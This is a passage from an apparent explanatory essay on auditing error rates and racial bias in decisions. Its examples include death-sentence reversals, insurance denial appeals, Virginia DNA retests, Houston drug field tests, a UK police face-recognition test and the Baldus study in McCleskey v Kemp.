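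These results rest on fewer cases than the totals suggest. The 9-point gap comes from 69 reversals in 184 white-victim cases and 19 reversals in 67 other cases, so six more reversals among the 67 would have closed it. Both this gap and the 3-point gap on direct appeal are significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). The Southern habeas gap is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.01), but there were only 32 habeas cases with minority defendants outside the South, too few to show that the bias is confined to the South. The direct appeals support that conclusion a little better, because 575 cases with minority defendants from other regions show no such gap, but the gap in the South was only 3.3 points and not significant.

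### Average cases and borderline cases

The test assumes that minority defendants' cases are alike whatever the victim's race. If they are not, two groups can have different error rates even if a court holds both to the same standard.

Suppose a court convicts everyone whose probability of guilt, given the evidence, is at least 90%. It convicts 100 people in Group A, 80 with a 99% probability of guilt and 20 with a 90% probability, so we would expect 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 of them to be innocent. It also convicts 100 people in Group B, 20 with a 99% probability and 80 with a 90% probability, so we would expect 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 of them to be innocent. Group B's error rate is almost three times as high because more of its cases are borderline, even though the court applied the same threshold to both groups.

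A court can also apply different standards to two groups and have nearly the same error rate for both. Suppose the court requires only an 80% probability of guilt for Group C and convicts 90 people at 99% and 10 people at 80%. We would expect 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 of them to be innocent, almost the same as in Group A. But the court would have acquitted the ten people convicted at 80% if they had belonged to Group A.

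An error rate is an average over everyone convicted or flagged, but the decision-maker's standard shows only in the weakest cases that still led to a conviction. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing average success rates can mislead. They developed a method that estimates each group's threshold and its spread of risk together. The same problem affects classifiers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a single threshold will typically produce different error rates when groups' risks are spread differently. An auditor who finds such a gap knows that the classifier makes more mistakes about one group, but can't conclude from the gap alone that anyone set a harsher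 threshold for it.

Average reversal rates for death sentences also depend on how many weak cases prosecutors bring. Liebman (2002) told a Senate committee that error rates are much higher in places that impose death in weak as well as strong cases. Gelman and colleagues found that, other things being equal, a death sentence was about seven times as likely to be reversed in the states and years with the most death sentences per homicide as in those with the fewest.

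Differences in the evidence could also produce Alesina and La Ferrara's results without racial bias in the court's standard. In their figures, reversals are more common when the defendant and victim are of different races, whether the defendant or the victim is white. If killings across racial lines more often involve strangers and doubtful eyewitnesses, more of them will be borderline cases, and even a fair court will make more mistakes in them.

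Alesina and La Ferrara tested this objection as far as they could. The most common aggravating circumstances, such as a murder committed during another violent felony, showed no imbalance between the racial combinations of defendant and victim. The habeas gap for minority defendants grew to 18 points when they looked only at murders committed during robberies, and was 15 points when they looked only at defendants with no connection to the community where the crime took place. These checks weaken the objection, but they cover the crime and the defendant, not the strength of the evidence. They also compared conviction rates in 1988 murder trials in 33 large counties and found no sign that the rates depended on the combination of races. However, that estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so it could easily have missed a difference as large as 9 points.

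They add that police or prosecutors might make the evidence look stronger than it is when a minority defendant is accused of killing a white person. The reversal gap would then reflect racial bias in the criminal justice system, though not necessarily in the court.

### Whether the higher courts are fair

The test also assumes that higher courts are less biased than trial courts. If appeal judges share the trial courts' bias, they will let more of the mistaken sentences stand, and the gap will understate that bias. The gap would overstate it only if appeal judges specifically favoured minority defendants who had killed white people. General sympathy for minority defendants would not have this effect, because the test compares minority defendants with each other.

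In *The Colours of Death Row*, a Bocconi University article about the study, the two economists say they know of no literature that documents such reverse discrimination. They also reasoned that it would be most common among liberal judges. But on federal panels whose judges were all appointed by Republican presidents, the gap was 13 points, larger than in the full sample. That is a good answer to the charge, though with fewer cases the result is again only weakly significant (p = 0.09).

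Gelman and colleagues, studying the same federal reviews, found that the race of the defendant and the victim had no discernible effect on reversal. The two findings may be compatible. Gelman and colleagues controlled for the strength of the grounds for reversal, and biased trials may produce stronger grounds. The gaps for white and minority defendants also run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out when combined. Across all defendants, federal judges reversed about 37% of the white-victim cases and 32% of the others.

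Even if every assumption holds, the test can't show that more of these defendants were innocent of murder. Alesina and La Ferrara call a defendant "innocent" if the crime did not deserve death, and they note that most of the errors were death sentences for guilty people. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 minority defendants to death for killing white people and later reverse 90 more of those sentences than they would have if the victims had not been white. The reversal rate would be the same whether all 90 defendants were innocent of murder or all 90 were murderers who should have gone to prison. If these cases ended like the retrials that Liebman and colleagues traced, about six of the 90 would be acquittals. White-victim cases are also slightly underrepresented on the lists of death-row exonerations, which suggests that harsher sentencing is the main explanation.

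### Overturned insurance denials

The closest equivalent to a reversal rate for automated decisions is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer overturns. American health insurers now have to publish this figure for prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before certain treatments. Insurers increasingly use AI to process these requests, but the published figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff.

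*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned in 2025. The share was 67% in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal programme mainly for older people. It was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

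Few denials are appealed, however. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed. The lower 2025 figure may not reflect a real change, because it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.

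If we count an overturned denial as an error, about 9% of all denials in 2024 were errors that appeals caught. Insurers upheld another 2% on appeal. Nobody reviewed the remaining 88.5%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. This is another case of selective labels. The 80.7% reversal rate would apply to all denials only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused.

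Reversal rates can even rank two groups in the wrong order. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and 300 of the denials in Group A and 200 in Group B are wrong. In Group A, one patient in ten appeals, whether or not the denial was wrong, so reviewers see 100 appeals and overturn 30 (30%). In Group B, only patients whose doctors think they have a strong case appeal, and reviewers see 50 appeals and overturn 40 (80%). The insurer seems to treat Group B much worse, although it made more mistakes about Group A. Dividing reversals by all denials still puts the groups in the wrong order, with 3% for Group A and 4% for Group B.

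Death sentences largely avoid this problem because direct appeal is automatic. Medicare Advantage has a weaker safeguard, in which an independent reviewer automatically examines any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic check. Federal inspectors have suggested that this outside scrutiny makes Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully, which may help explain their higher overturn rate. If so, the 67% rate reflects how carefully insurers review appeals as well as the quality of the original decisions, as California's reversal rates did under its two chief justices.

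An insurer may also overturn a denial simply because the doctor left out a document the first time. In 2024 Centene, one of the largest insurers, overturned 95.5% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 51%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, received more incomplete requests or reviewed appeals more generously, and we can't tell which from these figures.

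Under federal rules, insurers only have to publish one overturn rate for all medical services combined. They don't have to break it down by race, sex or age, or say how many appeals they received. A rule proposed in 2026 would require those counts but not a breakdown by type of treatment. Alesina and La Ferrara could fill in the missing races because court opinions are public and name the defendants. Insurers don't publish the names of patients they refuse, so outside researchers can't do the same for insurance denials.

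## Checking decisions against known truth: DNA retests, drug retests and face-recognition tests

Exonerations and overturned denials mostly reveal errors that somebody contested. A retest can also find errors that nobody contested, because researchers choose past decisions regardless of who protested and check each one against evidence that played no part in the original decision. A prisoner who stopped writing to lawyers years ago counts as much as one with a strong legal team.

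Few decisions can be checked against known truth, because the evidence must have survived and be good enough to settle the question. The best example from criminal justice came about by accident.

### Virginia's archived evidence

Mary Jane Burton worked at Virginia's state crime laboratory from 1973 to 1987 as a serologist, identifying blood and other body fluids. She attached cotton swab tips and small cloth clippings to the worksheets in her files so she could show a jury exactly what she had tested. The laboratory returned other evidence to the local authorities, and state policy was to destroy it. In 2001 lawyers began asking about a prisoner who wanted a DNA test, and staff found the clippings in his file. Paul Ferrara, who ran the laboratory, later said in an interview that there were thousands of such cases (quoted in Paviour, 2023). After the first tests cleared several people, the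 governor ordered tests in every eligible case.

Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012) analysed the results for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction*. Laboratory staff had searched more than 534,000 files from 1973 to 1987. About 3,000 contained evidence, 2,100 of those named a suspect, and 740 had ended in a felony conviction. Federal money covered only killings and sexual assaults, which left 634 cases with 715 convictions. A private laboratory tested the evidence in all of these cases, whether or not the convicted person had ever claimed innocence. Arizona, the other state in the federal programme, tested evidence only for prisoners who asked.

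| Result of the DNA test | Convictions involving sexual assault | Killings without sexual assault |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 195 (46%) | 270 (92%) |
| DNA points to the convicted person | 187 (44%) | 7 (2%) |
| DNA excludes the person, but this does not suggest innocence | 7 (2%) | 11 (4%) |
| DNA excludes the person and supports innocence | 33 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Total | 422 | 293 |

Many tests gave no answer because the file held no sample from the convicted person or the stain contained too little DNA. The estimated error rate depends on how we treat these cases. Dividing the 33 sexual assault convictions that look wrong by all 422 gives 8%, which counts every inconclusive case as a correct conviction. Dividing by the 227 whose tests gave an answer gives 15%, which assumes the inconclusive cases would have had the same error rate. If we assume nothing about them, the share could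 be anywhere from 8% to 54%.

For killings without a sexual assault, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to 94%, so we can learn almost nothing from the Virginia tests about most of the murders that lead to death sentences.

An exclusion can also mislead, since a stain on a victim's clothing may have nothing to do with the crime. The 2012 team had worked almost entirely from laboratory files, which often didn't show how a stain related to the crime. To fill that gap, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, asked 56 courthouses for records and found detailed files for 432 convictions and partial ones for another 131. In one rape case, the DNA excluded a man who had confessed to attempted rape and whose co-defendant had testified that both men took part. A urologist had said that the excluded man might have been impotent at the time,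 which would explain why he left no DNA.

Five researchers judged each such case separately and then agreed on a category. They moved 14 cases (12 according to their table) out of the group that supports innocence and none into it. They also added five earlier exonerations from the same archive. This gave 29 probable errors among 231 sexual assault convictions with a usable result, or 12.6%.

To allow for the inconclusive tests, the analysis gave extra weight to the usable cases that most resembled them in age and in whether the main offence was murder or rape. This lowered the estimate to 11.6% for all 430 sexual assault convictions in the revised data. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, but the adjustment is small.

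Walsh and colleagues say the figure may be an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. They never found a court file for seven of the cases they left in the innocent-looking group. The five added exonerations also raise the estimate. If all five involved a sexual assault, the unweighted estimate without them would be about 10.6%. Including them is fair as long as nobody left out earlier tests that confirmed guilt, and the team saw no sign of any.

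### Race in the Virginia results

The Virginia tests provide a set of cases in which the chance of finding an error did not depend on the prisoner, which Bjerk and Helland's model of DNA exonerations lacked. Roman and colleagues found no racial difference in how often DNA excluded people. Black people were 61% of those whom the DNA implicated and 60% of those it excluded. Among people whose sexual assault cases had a usable result, DNA excluded about 17% of Black people and 18% of white people. The inconclusive tests don't seem to hide a gap, because Black people were 56% of that group, and the difference from 61% could be due to chance.

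This is hard to reconcile with Bjerk and Helland's estimate that Black people convicted of rape had 2.74 times as many DNA exonerations per conviction as white people. If that ratio held in Virginia, only about 8 of the 40 excluded people would have been white, but 16 were. Any guilty people among the 40 would make a real difference look smaller, but even if a quarter of them were guilty, we would still expect only about 10 white people.

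Virginia may differ from the country as a whole, and most of its cases are older than the ones in Bjerk and Helland's study. Or innocent Black prisoners may have had a better chance of DNA exoneration than Bjerk and Helland thought likely. Forty exclusions in one state are too few to settle the question. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with a Black rate anywhere from half the white rate to 1.7 times the white rate. Cases with a Black defendant and a white victim made up 40% of the exclusions and 33% of the other cases. This is a faint sign of the cross-racial misidentification that the exoneration lists suggest, but the difference could easily be chance.

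The archive has another weakness. Roman and colleagues considered it a fair sample because laboratory supervisors had told them that cases were assigned to serologists without regard to difficulty. That makes Burton's cases typical, but not necessarily her work. The journalist Tessa Kramer has since raised concerns that Burton mishandled evidence and gave inaccurate testimony, and in 2024 Virginia passed a law setting up a review. It covers more than 7,000 cases, including those of eight men whom the state executed between 1986 and 1998, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Virginia Crime Commission to Review Eight Executions*. If Burton's testimony helped convict innocent people, her files contain more errors than the rest of the state's, which is another reason to treat 11.6% as a high estimate.

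### Drug tests after the guilty plea

American police often test a suspicious powder on the spot with a cheap chemical kit that changes colour if it detects a drug. In October 2009 Houston police arrested Michael Jones, 17, after a kit indicated cocaine. Two days later he pleaded guilty and received three years' probation. In most places nobody would have tested the powder again, but Houston's police laboratory often tested evidence even after a guilty plea. In 2011 it found no illegal drug in the sample.

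Gross and colleagues count 157 exonerations of this kind in Harris County, which includes Houston. The county accounts for more than a quarter of the Registry's drug exonerations and close to 90% of those for drug misdemeanours. Police elsewhere use the same kind of kit, so the county probably stands out because other laboratories stop testing when the defendant pleads guilty. Gross and colleagues think similar tests across the country would reveal thousands more false convictions.

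Most of these defendants seem to have pleaded guilty to get out of jail. Many couldn't afford bail, and prosecutors offered them a choice between a quick plea and months waiting for trial. More than half of the 157 pleaded guilty within four days of arrest, and half received two weeks in jail or less. A list built from complaints would have missed nearly all of them because their sentences were so short.

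Negative laboratory results cleared no one until officials acted on them. Jones's conviction stood until November 2015. Officials had overlooked or ignored most of the negative results before 2014, when the district attorney's office began tracing the defendants. Its audit that year found 298 guilty pleas since 2004 in which the laboratory had detected no drugs, according to the ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty*. The 157 exonerations are about half of that number. Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* gives a later Registry count of nearly 200 people cleared, or two-thirds. By either count, many people had not been officially cleared despite proof of their innocence in a government file.

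Black people are 62% of the 157 exonerees and 20% of the county's residents, so their exoneration rate per resident is about 6.5 times everyone else's. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Roadside Drug Tests Routinely Produce False Positives, ProPublica Reports* cites a separate count of 251 mistaken pleas, in which nearly 60% of the defendants were Black in a city that is 24% Black.

A kit reacts to the powder, not to its owner, so these figures don't mean that the kits were less accurate for Black people. If police test more harmless powders taken from Black people, more Black people will face false accusations even at the same false positive rate. Gross and colleagues attribute the Houston disparity to police searches. A 2008 federal study found that police across the country stopped Black and white drivers about equally often but searched Black drivers three times as often.

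The published counts also include only defendants whose powder turned out not to be a drug. To compare false discovery rates by race, we would need the race of every defendant whose powder the laboratory tested after a plea. The laboratory's files should contain most of that information, so Harris County is one of the few places where someone could calculate these rates.

Devon Anderson, then Harris County's district attorney, responded by requiring confirmation from the more accurate laboratory test before a guilty plea. The Houston police later stopped using the field kits altogether, though the police chief said the reason was the danger to officers of handling drugs such as fentanyl, according to ProPublica's *Houston Police End Drug Tests That Helped Produce Wrongful Convictions*.

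### Testing the UK police's face search

Face-recognition testers don't need to find old evidence, because they can photograph volunteers whose identity they already know. UK police make about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the search software, which is made by Cognitec. The Home Office published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute.

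The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, of whom 168 were white, 111 Black and 98 Asian. The pictures included police-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. To stand in for the police database, the testers used about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between the three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches in which the database also contained the volunteer's own portrait, and 3,914 in which it did not, so any face the software returned in those 3,914 was a mistake.

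The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face scoring above the threshold. It counts searches instead of people, unlike an ordinary false positive rate. The person at risk is somebody in the database who looks similar, not the person in the submitted image.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
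|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found only 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of white volunteers and 97.9% of Asian volunteers. At 0.80 it found nearly everyone, but the false matches were mostly of Black women and of Asian people of both sexes. Results for Black women and Black men differed widely, so an audit that reported only race would have missed the group with the worst result.

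The Black rate at 0.80 is well over 100 times the white rate, but that ratio is imprecise. The standard error of the white rate is 0.04%, the same as the rate itself, which happens when one person accounts for all of a group's false matches. One more white volunteer with a lookalike in the database could have doubled the rate. The gap itself is well established, since the testers put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a thousand.

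The testers also calculated whose faces would be wrongly returned if police submitted images of each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would be about 10% of those searched for but 25% of those wrongly returned as the best match. For Asian people, the figures are 8% and 31%. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because the test database was a third Black and a third Asian, and the real database must contain a much larger share of white faces.

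### How the police chose the lower threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, based on police documents, that police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. In September 2024 they learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its order the following month.

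Neither the council nor the Home Office would say which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

Whether the forces lost good leads or bad ones depends on the quality of their images. If they had raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 with images as good as the volunteers', the software would still have found about 93% of the people it had found before. Matches fell from 56 to 14 in every 100 searches, so at most 15 of the original 56 could have been the right person (14 divided by 0.93), and at least 41 would have been false leads. Police images are often worse, however, and a blurred photograph of the right person may score below 0.90, so some of the lost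 leads were probably correct. Checking a random sample of them against the outcomes of the investigations would have given a better answer than the forces' complaints.

The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer must examine every possible match, and that nobody may treat a match as evidence. It had also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version of its software and that later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

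A finding of "no significant variation" does not show that error rates are equal across groups. The National Physical Laboratory's testers count a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and the differences in false positives at the 0.85 setting were not. Yet the false positive rate at that setting was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, a significance test can easily miss a difference that would matter over 25,000 searches a month.

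Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not been told, despite regular meetings. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, spoke of "a concerning in-built bias".

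In March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, called on all police forces to test routinely for bias (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). The Home Office had planned to try out the new algorithm early that year, and had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the old one had harmed anyone. The inspectors' November report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement had not solved the problem by the time of the inspection. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers had relied on one too heavily. The week before the report came out, the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog (Home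 Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

The inspectors' findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, that human checks would catch the software's mistakes. By November 2025 the forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match.

### Good photographs and street images

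The UK results fit those of a much larger American test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, published in 2019 by Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. With American police photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians, and higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. Women usually had higher rates than men.

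The gap varied by product. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives, and several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Different training photographs are a plausible explanation. NIST has continued to test new algorithms and publish results by group, which helps police forces choose a product. But a force can still create a gap by setting the threshold too low.

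Tests like these can understate errors in real use. In the UK test, photographers set aside and retook any picture that was blurred or showed the subject with closed eyes. Police can't retake an image from a shop's camera, and the inspectors found that officers had searched with blurred images and images containing several faces. Scottish police ran 3,813 searches on the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* attributes the low number of matches in Scotland to bad images.

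Blur can lower the scores of right and wrong matches alike, so poor images do not necessarily raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. But a high threshold misses too many of the right people on poor images, which gives police a reason to lower it. Police may therefore never use a threshold that looks fair in a test on clear photographs.

The UK police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has about 100 times as many chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a search that returned a false match 2.7% of the time with 180,000 photographs would do so 94% of the time with 19 million. That calculation is too simple, because the police got a possible match of any kind in only 56% of searches, probably at a similar threshold. But the difference in size makes the rates in the table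 more useful for comparing groups and settings than for predicting how often a real search returns a false match.

Results from the street have the opposite weakness, because the conditions are real but the right answers are mostly unknown. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with live cameras and had one false match. Officers find false matches quickly because they stop the person and check. But nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed, and one false match is too few to compare error rates across groups.

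Militaries can also check a sample of a system's output before acting on the rest. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and judged that about 90% were linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said the army then approved wide use of the lists, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before a strike. Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the false discovery rate was about 10%, or some 3,700 of the 37,000 people the system reportedly marked. The army judged the sample using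 its own intelligence, so the check was less independent than a DNA test. The officers also said the army kept changing the score needed to make someone a target, and each change would have altered the error rate that the sample had measured.

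## Holding the case constant and changing race: sentencing studies, mock juries and language models

A murder trial has no record of the correct answer, unlike a face-recognition test, where the testers know whose face is in each photograph. Researchers can still find out whether race influenced the outcome by comparing cases that are alike except for the race of the defendant or the victim. With real trials, they have to adjust statistically for everything else that differs. In an experiment, they can write one case file and change only the name, the photograph or the dialect.

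Neither version of the test measures how often the decisions are wrong. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 files about innocent people, once with typically white names and once with typically Black names. The first flags 300 people under either set of names. The second flags 20 under the white names and 40 under the Black names. Only the first program passes the test, but its false positive rate is 30%, while the second's is at most 4%.

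Holding the case file constant also hides any bias in how the file was made. A confession that Chicago detectives obtained by torture looks like strong evidence on paper, so a researcher who compares only cases with equally strong evidence will miss the bias that the police introduced.

### The Baldus study of Georgia

In the best-known study of this kind, the law professor David Baldus, with Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, analysed more than 2,000 murder cases from Georgia in the 1970s. The study became famous through the appeal of Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia jury sentenced to death in 1978 for killing a white police officer during a furniture store robbery. The US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *McCleskey v Kemp* (1987) gives the raw figures.

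| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 70% | 22% |
| White | White | 32% | 8% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |
| White | Black | 19% | 3% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants received a death sentence. The rate for Black defendants was lower because death sentences were rare when the victim was Black, and only about one in seven Black defendants had killed white people, while most white defendants had. If the victim's race is ignored, the overall rates seem to show a bias against white people.

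The raw figures mix different kinds of cases, such as killings during robberies and killings in family quarrels. Baldus and his colleagues collected 230 nonracial variables about the cases. In a model that adjusted for 39 of them, killing a white victim multiplied a defendant's odds of a death sentence by 4.3, and being Black multiplied them by 1.1. The Court described these figures as how many times "as likely" a death sentence was, but the 4.3 applies to odds, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race of Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions* correctly states. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 1% of defendants would be sentenced to death for killing a Black victim, multiplying the odds by 4.3 gives about 4% for a white victim. If the starting figure is 50%, the result is 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

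The racial gap was widest where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. Baldus sorted the cases into eight levels by how aggravated the crime was, and testified that the racial effects disappeared in the worst cases, where nearly everyone would agree on a death sentence if the penalty was to be used at all. In the middle range, which included McCleskey's case, 34.4% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims, according to the opinion's footnotes on FindLaw. Of every 34 people sentenced to death for a mid-range killing of a white person, about 20 would have been spared if the victim had been Black.

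In Georgia, the defendant's race mattered much less than the victim's. But in Philadelphia, Baldus, Woodworth and local colleagues found that the odds of a death sentence were 3.9 times as high for Black defendants, after adjusting for the severity of the crime and the defendant's background, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in Black and White*.

Appeals did not close the gap in Georgia between cases with white victims and cases with Black victims. *Whom the State Kills*, by Phillips and Marceau, followed Baldus's cases to the end of the legal process. It found that the execution rate was 17 times as high in cases with white victims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*. The raw difference in death sentences had been about eightfold to elevenfold, depending on rounding. The 17-fold figure is imprecise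 because Georgia executed so few people for killing Black victims.

### What the critics said

Georgia's main statistical witness, Joseph Katz, argued that killings of white people tended to be worse crimes. They more often happened during robberies, while killings of Black people more often grew out of quarrels. That difference explains part of the raw gap, which is why the figures need adjusting. But it doesn't explain the gap of 20 percentage points that remained among cases Baldus had placed at similar levels of aggravation.

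The federal trial judge rejected the study for several reasons. He thought the questionnaires had not captured how bad each crime was. In some cases the researchers lacked information about plea offers or the credibility of witnesses. Adding 20 more variables to the largest model sharply reduced the statistical significance of race, and race was closely correlated with many of the other variables. He also objected that the 230-variable model accounted for less than half of the variation in sentences.

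That last objection is the weakest, because a model can measure the average effect of race without predicting each jury's decision, just as a study can show that smoking causes cancer without predicting which smokers will get it. The missing information is a more serious problem. If witnesses were less convincing in cases with Black victims, prosecutors would have had a nonracial reason to settle for life imprisonment, and no model could adjust for this because nobody had recorded it.

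A separate study by Arnold Barnett gives some support to Baldus's ranking of the crimes, though less to his estimate for race. Barnett classified the Georgia cases by a more intuitive method, without Baldus's computer models. *Monitoring and Evaluating Contemporary Death Sentencing Systems* (Baldus, Woodworth and Pulaski, 1985) compared the two methods and found that, under both, more than half of the death sentences were in proportion to those in similar cases.

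The best evidence against a racial effect comes from federal cases. In a 2006 RAND Corporation study by Stephen Klein, Richard Berk and Laura Hickman, three teams separately analysed federal prosecutors' decisions to seek the death penalty between 1995 and 2000. In the raw data, prosecutors sought death more often when the victims were white, but the difference disappeared once the teams adjusted for how heinous the crimes were. The researchers urged caution about relying on statistical models for such a question.

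Both findings could be right. In the federal system, the attorney general reviews potential death penalty cases from the whole country, whereas each Georgia county elected its own prosecutor. The RAND teams also studied only the decision to seek death in murders already in the federal system. Their results would not show any racial bias in deciding which murders to prosecute there, or in the juries' later decisions.

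### Why McCleskey lost

The Supreme Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, assumed that the statistics were valid without deciding whether the trial judge was right about the study, but he did not assume that race had influenced any sentencing decision in Georgia. He wrote in a footnote that even a sophisticated analysis shows only a risk that race influenced some decisions and a smaller risk that it influenced a particular one.

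McCleskey's first claim was under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so he had to prove that someone in his own case had discriminated on purpose. Courts accept statistics as proof of intent in cases about hiring discrimination or officials leaving Black people off jury lists. Powell argued that a death sentence is different because every jury is new and weighs countless facts about one crime, and because the state had no practical way to explain the decisions of hundreds of juries. Since criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court would require "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

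The second claim relied on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Powell worried that if a statistical pattern by race could invalidate a death sentence, prisoners could challenge any punishment by pointing to any irrelevant factor, even a defendant's "facial characteristics". He thought legislatures were better placed to weigh such studies.

Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that a candid lawyer would have told McCleskey that his victim's race would probably decide whether he lived or died. Justice John Paul Stevens proposed limiting Georgia's death penalty to the most serious crimes, where Baldus had found that the victim's race made no difference. Stevens argued that this would remove most of the discrimination. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991.

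Powell was right about the limits of the evidence. If 20 of 34 death sentences depended on the victim's race, no statistical model can pick out which 20. But a court that requires proof about the individual case will then never accept such evidence, however large the disparity. An auditor can likewise find that a classifier flags one group too readily without being able to tell any flagged person whether their own case was affected.

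### The Racial Justice Acts

Some legislatures took up Powell's suggestion. North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 let prisoners use statistics to show that race had been a significant factor in death sentencing or jury selection, and the remedy was life without parole. In 2012 Marcus Robinson became the first to win. His main evidence was a study by researchers at Michigan State University, who found that prosecutors had struck eligible Black people from capital juries at about twice the rate of others. Three more prisoners won later that year. The legislature narrowed the law and in 2013 repealed it. In 2020 the state's supreme court ruled that the repeal could not cancel claims already filed, and it restored the four life sentences. In February 2025 a judge also ruled for Hasson Bacote, whose death sentence the governor had commuted a few weeks earlier.

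California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 goes further by covering all crimes, and a later law extended it to old convictions. Komarla (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* that a defendant can argue that prosecutors in the county charged people of their race more severely than others in similar cases, or that judges gave them longer sentences. The defendant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. They must first show a substantial likelihood of a violation, and can then ask the prosecution for data and put the case to a judge.

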